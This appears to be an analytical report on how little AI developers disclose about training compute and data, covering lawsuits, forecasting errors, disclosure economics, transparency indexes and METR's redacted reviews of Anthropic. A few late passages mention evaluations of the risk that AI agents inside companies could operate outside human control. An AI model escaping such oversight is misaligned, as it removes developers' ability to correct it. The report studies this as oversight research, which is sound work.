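The public sees only a small part of the evidence in these cases. Early in a lawsuit, the two sides usually agree on a protective order, which the judge approves. It lets a company label documents confidential, or restrict them to the other side's lawyers and approved experts. Authors suing OpenAI agreed that their representatives would inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. The experts may learn which books are in a dataset, but the order forbids them from telling anyone outside the case.

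Information about training data can become public during a lawsuit when a judge quotes it in a ruling or refuses to seal a filing. In January 2025, Judge Chhabria rejected Meta's request to black out large parts of the documents about LibGen, writing that the company was trying to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business secrets. A settlement usually prevents further disclosure. Witnesses in *Bartz* would have testified publicly about the downloads at a trial scheduled for December 2025, but the parties settled three months earlier.

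Courts have continued to rule on access in 2026, but one of the most prominent rulings concerns outputs. In January, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give news organizations and authors 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. These may show whether the model reproduces articles for users, but they are weak evidence of what was in its training data, for the same reasons as any other test based on outputs. They too are under a protective order.

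Court records also appear late and have gaps. The Anthropic downloads took place in 2021 and 2022 but became public in 2025, after the company had released several generations of models. Lawsuits reflect the interests of people who can afford to sue, so the public record contains far more about books and news than about forum posts, software or video. Court records rarely show how a developer filtered its data, because copyright claims seldom depend on it.

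### What fully open projects publish

Researchers can search a fully open model's training data for a document instead of using a statistical test to infer whether it was included. The developers of Pythia and OLMo published the training data, versions of each model saved during training, and the exact order of the training batches. *CheckMIABench* depended on all three, and Wang and colleagues note that they could not have done the same work with Llama or Qwen.

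The Olmo 3 team answers all four questions. It describes its sources and how it collected them, and publishes the code it used to filter the text. The data is also public, so anyone can check the description against it.

Even among the fully open releases that Islam and Zaman audited, most gave no adequate breakdown of their data by language or subject area, though outsiders could calculate both. Olmo 3 also lost credit that its predecessor had earned for identifying the other models it depended on. Outsiders would find that gap harder to fill, because they can't always tell which model wrote a piece of text.

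Publishing a dataset does not mean that the websites in it consented to its use, either. Dolma, the collection behind the first OLMo models, was one of the three datasets in which about half the tokens came from sites with restrictive terms. The Swiss developers of Apertus went further than most to respect websites' restrictions, removing pages collected years earlier if the sites had since blocked them in robots.txt.

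Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, is also one of the largest models whose training data has been documented in this way. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is roughly 75 times Apertus's, and no developer appears to have published a comparable account of its data for a model trained with that much compute.

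## What the gaps do to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters fit a trend to many models and extend it, so they rarely need an exact figure for any one model. Missing and uncertain values matter to the extent that they change the trend.

### Trends without the largest models

A chart can show only the models for which someone has published or estimated a value, as Epoch AI notes about its own database. If the developers of the largest models are the first to stop publishing, the chart loses its highest points and growth seems to slow.

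The largest parameter counts in Stanford HAI's AI Index have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising, probably because the parameter counts of some larger models are undisclosed. If compute grew fivefold a year and developers kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant, the largest models would now have about 11 times as many parameters as three years ago. But developers have had good reasons to train smaller models on more data, so part of the plateau may be real.

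An invented example shows how large the effect on a growth rate can be. Suppose the compute of the largest model grows fivefold a year for four years, or 625-fold in total. The first leader's developer publishes its figure but the last one's does not, and the largest model still visible used a tenth of the true leader's compute. Visible growth is then 62.5-fold:

62.5^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

The forecaster sees compute grow 2.8-fold a year instead of fivefold. Extending that trend for four more years gives an estimate 100 times too low, because it starts ten times too low and the slower growth adds another factor of ten. The growth rate is wrong only because the gap widened. If the largest visible model had always used a tenth of the leader's compute, the forecaster would have the right growth rate and the estimate would stay ten times too low.

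The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extends compute growth of about fivefold a year to 2030, which gives roughly 3,000 times today's level. Five years of growth at 2.8-fold a year would give about 170 times.

The most recent data may already have this problem. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, which would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. The list of known runs can't show whether growth slowed or some developer trained a larger model and published too little for an estimate.

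### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators who use compute thresholds want to know how many models will exceed them. An estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI labels "Speculative" has a 90 percent range of roughly 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, so the model's true compute could be below 10²⁵, above 10²⁶, or in between. The table shows how likely a model is to be above or below these thresholds for each label, assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

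| Label on an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ | 90 percent range (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ | 95% | 4% |
| Likely | 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁶ | 78% | 19% |
| Speculative | 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶ | 70% | 28% |

If ten models have such speculative estimates, counting by central values puts none of them above 10²⁶, but the expected number above it is almost three. Errors in the other direction would not necessarily cancel this undercount, because there are usually more models just below a high threshold than above it.

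In Epoch AI's list of 33 large models, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have training compute estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, so it could be above or below that threshold. GPT-4.5 is listed at 6.4 × 10²⁵, a figure imputed from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too low by a factor of 1.6, the model is above the threshold, and most of the hardware evidence also puts it there. The list contains one, two or three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the true values for Opus 4 and GPT-4.5.

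In May 2025, Epoch AI projected such counts to 2030. It forecast the compute of each year's largest run from spending, chip performance and training time. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, with an adjustment for the number of models near the top.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
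| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The projection covers only publicly known, notable models, and it extrapolates from those with compute estimates. Epoch AI considers the missing estimates a minor problem, because including the models without them would raise the projected number of notable models released in 2030 only from 140 to 155.

That seems too optimistic. The two figures converge because the number of models with estimates had grown faster since 2010 than the number of notable models overall, at 18 percent a year against 12. But the number with estimates has fallen slightly since 2021, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to incomplete data, and developers have become more secretive. The missing models are also unlikely to be typical. If most of them are large, 15 extra models could increase the number of models above 10²⁶ by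 considerably more than their share of the total suggests.

Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting model counts for 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four high thresholds. This is a useful check on the trend, but the predictions and the actual counts both come from the same database, so the test could not detect models that have no estimates.

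The 2026 data do not allow a proper check either. The median scenario had 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, but Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025 and includes only three such models even with Grok 4 added. Most of the shortfall probably reflects missing estimates, though it would take the developers' own figures to confirm this. At 40 percent utilization, about 29,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That many chips would provide less than 2 percent of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

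### Scale, algorithms or data

Forecasters also need to know why models are improving. If most of the gain comes from larger training runs, progress will slow when money or electricity runs short. If most of it comes from better methods, progress could continue without more chips, and smaller developers could catch up quickly. Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much less compute a model needs to reach the same performance.

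An estimate of the contribution from better training methods is only as accurate as the compute estimate behind it. Suppose a new model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 100 times the compute. If the developer used 50 times as much compute, better methods contributed a factor of 2, but if it used 5 times as much, they contributed a factor of 20.

Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold once their error margins are included, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The article's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. It attributes the spread in estimates mainly to a shortage of good data, including data on training compute, and says there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend.

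Some researchers rely on the few developers that publish enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses the formula:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from scale and b is the quality of the training recipe (algorithms and data). To measure k, the researchers needed models of several sizes trained with the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all Meta's Llama models. The average k implies that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The estimate is fourfold using only Llama 2 and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1, so the estimate for the whole industry depends heavily on which Llama family the analyst uses.

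Other researchers fill the gaps with guesses. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and attributed 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to training compute. For large closed models, they used parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes its own estimates. Those counts imply that GPT-4.5 was trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate and 15 times the middle of its hardware-based range.

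That one number greatly affects the result. In the study's model, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers). The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. With the website's figure, extra compute accounts for 2.9, more than the whole gain. If the 0.79 is held fixed, the hardware estimate would reduce compute's contribution to about 2.0, or 79 percent of the gain, and the benchmark estimate would reduce it to 1.5, or 60 percent. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from the website, and compute remained the largest factor. But excluding those models removes the biggest closed ones, so the second analysis covers a different frontier.

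A third method is to find the models that reached a given level of performance with the least compute and measure how fast that minimum fell. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* did this with Epoch AI's compute estimates and found an efficiency gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Its author expects that leaving out closed models without good estimates made the result too low. Trend lines fitted to so few models can also give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, a year's gain would be more than 200-million-fold.

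Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead, so they knew the compute exactly. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these explained less than a tenfold gain, while untested innovations might contribute up to another tenfold. Much of the rest appeared only as models grew. The transformer was 6 times as efficient as the older design it replaced at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. They attribute 88 percent of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data.

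If this is right, many efficiency gains would shrink or stop if compute stopped growing. But the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10²³ FLOP. To turn the gains into a yearly rate, the researchers also had to use the published compute trend for notable models, which depends on disclosure.

None of these methods cleanly separates algorithms from data. Epoch AI's article suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though their designs are not that different. Distillation can explain part of such gains. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Outsiders usually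 don't know whether a closed model was trained with a teacher.

Forecasts compound these uncertainties. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms to estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. Multiplying them assumes that algorithmic gains don't depend on scale, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call into question. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites efficiency gains of 3-fold to 60-fold a year and points out that a compute threshold would have to fall as efficiency improves. After two years, matching today's 10²⁶ FLOP models would take about 10²⁵ FLOP at the low rate and 3 × 10²² at the high one.

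*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) measures how much this uncertainty matters to a forecast of whether AI doing AI research could make progress keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and efficiency to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. The central estimate was 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, just above the required 1, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. This happened in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs combined.

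### When errors average out

Forecasts can tolerate inaccurate compute estimates for individual models if their errors are independent, because such errors largely cancel. Suppose 60 models are released evenly over seven years, their training compute follows a trend of fivefold growth a year, and every compute estimate is rated "Speculative", with independent errors. The fitted growth rate would still have a 90 percent chance of being between about 4-fold and 6.2-fold a year.

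Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and other models supports this. Adding 11 imputed values hardly changed the result, nor did several other choices in the analysis. For models from outside China, Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.8-fold a year using the ten largest models at any time and 4.2-fold using only the largest. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if compute kept growing fourfold a year. The first model in its data to do so was Grok 3, released in February 2025.

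Averaging does not remove errors that have a common cause that changes over time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all stopped publishing key facts about their largest models within a few years of one another, as those models became commercial products. Large, recent models are therefore more likely to be missing from the data, and size and date are the two variables in the trend. Adding hundreds of well-documented small models would make the fitted line look more precise but would not correct the error caused by the missing large ones.

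Imputed values can instead make compute growth look too fast. Epoch AI did not impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, so algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high. If analysts kept imputing compute from the same curve while efficiency improved threefold a year, true compute growth of twofold a year would look like sixfold growth.

Chip sales and company spending avoid some of these problems because the figures come from suppliers and financial accounts. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. But totals have their own accounting problems. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That total mixes two accounting methods,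 because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share.

Estimates of the world's total AI computing capacity are good evidence of how fast the industry is growing, but they do not determine the size of the largest training run. That capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it must last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips each year. Epoch AI expects that the leading developers may use a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, after which their growth would depend more closely on chip production. To predict how soon that will slow the growth of the largest runs, forecasters need to know how much of its capacity each developer now devotes to a single run.

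## Why developers do not volunteer the information

AI developers withhold some facts about training, even though a developer knows how much compute it used to train a model and could publish the figure with little effort. Economic theory gives a reason to expect competition to bring out such facts without any law, but the argument does not hold for AI training. The reasons it fails help explain which facts companies withhold.

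### Why silence should collapse

Suppose that many firms sell AI models whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own model's quality, buyers do not, and any firm can publish the truth at no cost. If no firm publishes, buyers pay for average quality, which is 0.5. Every firm above 0.5 can get a better price by publishing. Buyers then know that the silent firms' models are between 0 and 0.5 and value them at 0.25, so the firms above 0.25 publish as well. The value buyers place on the silent firms' models keeps halving until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing.

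Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both describe it. Unravelling works only if buyers know that the firm has the information, agree on what would be good news and care enough to pay for it. The firm must also be unable to lie, and publishing must cost it nothing.

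### How silence survives

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of publishing, such as the help that the information gives to competitors. Call the cost c, on the same scale as quality, and suppose that firms below some level t stay silent. Buyers value a silent firm at t/2, the average for that group. A firm of quality q that publishes gets q − c. The firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

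t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If the cost of publishing, c, is 0.3, the 60 percent of firms with quality below 0.6 stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 0.3. A firm of quality 0.5 would keep only 0.2 after paying to publish, so it accepts the valuation of 0.3, even though that is too low. Buyers can no longer assume that a silent firm has the worst quality, because many decent firms are silent too. If c is 0.5 or more, no firm publishes.

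This calculation assumes that buyers pay the full value of any quality they learn about. If the price reflects only a share s of the difference, developers earn less by publishing and the threshold rises to 2c/s. Even a small cost can then keep every developer from publishing.

| Cost of publishing | Silent firms if buyers pay the full difference | If they pay half | If they pay a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
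| 0.05 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) showed that firms may withhold information even when publishing is free, as long as outsiders cannot tell whether they have it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a quarter of firms don't know their own quality. These firms average 0.5 and have nothing to publish. Informed firms below one third also stay silent. They make up another quarter of the market and average one sixth, so the silent firms as a whole average one third. If outsiders value every silent firm at that average, an informed firm below it would gain nothing by publishing.

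### Costs and benefits of each fact

Knowing how much compute a developer used helps rivals work out whether it succeeded through scale or better methods, and so whether to buy more chips or look for the method. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute may keep it secret because they see it as a core competitive advantage. Knowing how the training data was prepared is even more useful to rivals, because they can apply it directly. For example, one ingredient, Nvidia's generated questions and answers, raised a model's score on a science test by 11 points.

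The main risk of disclosing data sources is legal. Meta named Books3 as a source for its first Llama model, and authors used the admission to sue. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) points out that a developer could also be liable for private data or illegal images in its training set. These risks last longer than the commercial value of a compute figure. Anthropic settled in 2025 over books it had downloaded in 2021 and 2022. By then, few rivals would have cared how much compute it had used in those years. A developer could therefore make a compute figure fairly harmless by publishing it a year or two late, but delay would do less to reduce the risk of naming its data sources.

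Customers give developers little reason to disclose training compute or training data. A company choosing a model to write software can try several on its own code, and would learn almost nothing more from their training compute. A high compute figure could mean a powerful model or a wasteful developer, so buyers have no particular reason to think badly of a company that leaves it out.

The information companies do publish fits this explanation. Twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index published results of capability tests, which help to sell a model. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. All thirteen published their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court.

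Most of the benefit from compute and data figures goes to forecasters, regulators, authors and safety researchers, who do not pay for the model. A company that considers only its own profit will ignore that benefit, however large it is.

Buyers also have little reason to trust the figures, because nobody audits them. In 2024 the company Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 A100 chips for 74 days, using 910,000 GPU-hours and 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. But that many chips running for 74 days would use 1.8 million GPU-hours. The FLOP figure implies a normal utilization of about 40 percent if the chips ran for 1.8 million GPU-hours, but an implausible 80 percent if they ran for 910,000. Writer may have made a simple mistake, but readers can't tell which figure is right.

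Developers also lack a common definition of training compute. A developer that counts research, failed runs and synthetic data appears to use more compute than one that reports only its final run. Careful companies therefore have some reason to disclose nothing until everyone counts the same way.

Dye's case applies to some facts better than others. A developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy or water they used, and one that has scraped millions of websites may not know who owns the text. In 2024 some developers told the Index team that only the companies or people using their models had the information it wanted. The 2025 Index requires a company that says it doesn't have a figure to name who does, which makes it harder to pass off a refusal as ignorance. A developer can't plausibly claim not to know the compute of its final training run, because it had to plan and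 pay for the run.

### The reasons companies give

OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving the model's size, compute and data out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. By 2025 such explanations had become routine. Anthropic repeated the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators in the Index, calling the information proprietary and citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged for 33 indicators that it did not publish the information. Google did so for 30 and sometimes added a specific reason.

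| Information withheld | Google's reason, as summarized by Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Training data and how Google acquired it | Attackers could plant harmful material in the data |
| Compute and model design | Rivals could learn trade secrets or reverse-engineer the model |
| Environmental impact | The industry has no standard method of reporting it |
| Total cost of the model | The figure is highly confidential business information |
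| Some effects of the model's use | They are hard to measure |

Copyright is not among these reasons, although Wan and colleagues think that ongoing lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. A company would be unlikely to give that reason in public because it could look like an admission, so companies' stated reasons are incomplete evidence of their motives.

Google's answer on compute also shows that a common definition would not be enough to get developers to disclose it. The company said it endorsed the methodology of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety industry group it helped found, but declined to give a number. It explained that a FLOP count and a parameter count, together with the model's design and a summary of the data, could reveal its approach to competitors.

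### Testing the explanation against the Index

If customers' demands determine what companies publish, companies that sell mainly to businesses should publish more. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its legal and technical risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary user to ask about the data. The four companies in the 2025 Index that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, while the seven that also run consumer apps averaged 30. The business-focused companies scored about five times as much as the rest on how they made their models.

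Part of this gap comes from who wrote the reports. All four business-focused companies prepared their own, which tends to raise the score, but only two of the seven mixed ones did. Most of the gap remains among companies that wrote their own reports, since the other three (Google, OpenAI and Meta) averaged 36. But four companies are a small group, and Amazon scored only 39.

IBM's marketing supports the same explanation. IBM contrasts its Granite models with others trained on pirated data, so it apparently expects some customers to pay for models trained on data that wasn't pirated. Unravelling should begin this way, with disclosure by the company that has the most favorable information.

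Customer demand for information does not always lead to public disclosure. Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024 that they had taken part because customers had asked about transparency. Others said they gave customers more information than they could share publicly. One company that declined to take part in 2025 argued that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business-focused company. A large buyer can get answers under a confidentiality agreement, which removes the commercial pressure to give them to anyone else.

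The largest American developers have similar disclosure practices. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of a range from 14 to 95. They scored considerably lower than the other companies on disclosing how they made their models and slightly higher on disclosing their policies for using them. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and companies with similar rivals, lawyers and customers could arrive at similar policies independently.

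The companies also differ far more than a single industry-wide incentive would predict. IBM received full marks for disclosing how it had made its model, while Mistral received zero. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities matter a great deal. They are probably right, but part of the variation fits Verrecchia's model, in which firms publish when the benefits exceed the cost. IBM's documented model was small and cheap, so OpenAI or Google would have learned very little from its compute figure. A company training one of the world's largest models has more to lose by disclosing that information.

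### The rise of 2024 and the fall after it

In 2023 the Index team searched for public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to report on the same 100 indicators, and they reported much that they had never published. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. The share of compute indicators that companies met rose from 17 to 51 percent, and six companies gave new information on compute use.

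Ending some of the earlier silence therefore took developers little effort. Bommasani and colleagues describe several non-strategic causes for it. A large developer may need lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives to approve an answer, and several companies seemed to have misunderstood what an indicator required. A direct request with a deadline and published scores gives someone inside the company a reason to collect the answers.

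Developers whose secrets were worth least responded best to the request for information. AI21 Labs gained 50 points over its 2023 score. OpenAI gained one point, for an answer about detecting machine-written content, and disclosed nothing new about GPT-4's training. For training data, legal risk seems to have mattered more than inconvenience. The score for access to training data fell from 20 to 7 percent while every other topic improved, and Bommasani and colleagues attribute the drop to the companies' potential liability. Aleph Alpha stated that German copyright law required it to delete training data after use, so it had nothing to share.

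By 2025 the effect had weakened. Fewer companies agreed to write a report (one said its team was too busy), and most of those scored in both years did worse. Unravelling should have produced the opposite result, because the 2024 edition had a clear leader. StarCoder, an open coding model from Hugging Face, ServiceNow and the BigCode research collaboration, had scored 85 and met all 32 indicators on how its developers built it, but hardly any of the companies below it were under enough pressure to catch up.

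Wan and colleagues connect the cases where developers began disclosing less to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Researchers earn credit for describing how they got a result, an incentive that is weaker for companies that make money by selling it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in OpenAI's documentation, which gives less research detail as the models become part of products with more practical uses.

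### What voluntary commitments covered

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and others signed later. The companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, among other things. They did not promise to publish training compute, dataset size or data sources, so a company could keep every commitment without disclosing any of the three.

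The signatories also promised to protect unreleased model weights against theft. Wang and co-authors looked for public evidence of this in a 2025 study, which Wan and colleagues cite, and found that eleven of the sixteen signatories had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. The eleven may have kept their promise, which did not require them to describe their security, but outsiders could not tell. In the 2025 Index, eight of thirteen companies described their security measures, some for the first time in response to the Index's request.

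The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, came closer to a duty to publish. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to be open about how they carried out the commitments. But they could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Each company decided for itself whether these exceptions applied, and most of the reasons developers give for not disclosing compute and training data would fit them.

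Results have been uneven even for risk thresholds, which the Seoul commitments explicitly required. Mistral and xAI signed the commitments, but neither earned the 2025 Index's point for disclosing thresholds. Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google was keeping its public commitments to release such documents.

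A more recent pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, moves away from publication. Companies that signed it, including Anthropic in 2026, promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, so only outsiders the company has agreed to admit see the information.

### Disclosure to a chosen evaluator

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets selected outside groups examine the information and publish their conclusions. One of them is METR, a nonprofit evaluator, whose staff received access similar to that of employees.

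METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is one result of this arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

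METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish this conclusion freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

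METR had negotiated the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that Anthropic chose to withhold it, which rules out Dye's explanation for silence. Anthropic evidently thought helping its rivals would be worse than any suspicion the redactions might cause.

Private access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up that AI had brought to its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR saw, was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one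 of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report could not have made that criticism. That METR published it is also some evidence of independence, even though an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to avoid disputes.

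How much a company redacts seems to depend on the subject. Earlier in 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about misbehaving agents may embarrass a developer, but competitors can learn little from it about how to build a better model, whereas they could learn a great deal from evidence about what speeds up research.

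Anthropic had also shared private evidence with METR earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists an unpublished supplement to Anthropic's February risk report, with results from internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR had also seen five passages missing from the public version. Selective disclosure was therefore a regular practice, at least at Anthropic, before the November study made its limits obvious.

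### How good the case for secrecy is

The trade secrets argument is stronger for detailed recipes, such as the data mix, than for whether a run took 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Google is right that several harmless-looking numbers can reveal more in combination. For example, rivals can estimate the token count from compute and active parameters. The compute total alone reveals much less. Epoch AI already publishes compute estimates for many large models, and rivals probably know more than the public does because they hire one another's staff and buy from the same suppliers. A developer could also round its figure to one significant digit or wait to publish it until the next model was out.

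Security is a good reason to withhold some details about training data. An attacker who knew which websites a developer collects from could plant text there for the next model to learn. But an attacker could not use the total amount of training data, or a list of printed books the developer had bought and scanned, to find a place to plant text. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both cite security when they decline to answer other questions, yet published enough about protecting their model weights to earn the point for that topic. If they can safely describe some of their defenses, security cannot justify a general refusal to answer.

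Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is harder to dismiss, because acting on it can benefit the public as well as the company. If AI is advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up, publishing a way to advance faster could harm everyone. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders wanted development as a whole to slow down. A company that holds this view and one interested only in profit would both keep their best methods secret, so outsiders can't infer a company's motive from its secrecy.

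Cotra nevertheless argues that evidence about risk should be public. The study of how AI might escape human control is young and has no settled methods of measurement, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment. If only the conclusions are published, other researchers cannot challenge or improve that judgment, and safety standards cannot develop.

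METR's own account supports this argument. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Additional readers would help most with ambiguous evidence. But publishing everything might well have led Anthropic to refuse access altogether, and METR's conclusions are better than none.

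The California policy report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends "trust but verify", which means requiring companies to publish information and letting independent parties check it. Under such a rule, no company would give its rivals an advantage by being the only one to publish. Each would lose some secrets but learn some of its competitors', though the companies with the best methods would still lose the most.

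### Why some developers disclose more

Releasing a model's weights removes several of the reasons for secrecy. Anyone with the weights can already study the design, so the developer gives away little more by describing it. Other people also have to run and adapt the model themselves, so good documentation makes them more likely to choose it. In the 2025 Index, the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average than the eight with closed ones, and most of the difference came from what they disclosed about how they had made their models.

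Mistral's 2024 entry was the open-weight Mistral 7B, and its 2025 entry was the closed Medium 3. Its score for disclosing how it made its model fell by 15 points, to zero. The switch to a closed model may help explain the drop, since a company that sells access to such a model has more to protect, but Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025, which could have affected the score.

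Open weights do much less to reduce the legal risk from training data. None of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman audited described its data sources in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the dataset. Of the five open-weight companies in the Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. A company may release weights to win users or weaken a competitor, and neither aim requires it to explain where the data came from.

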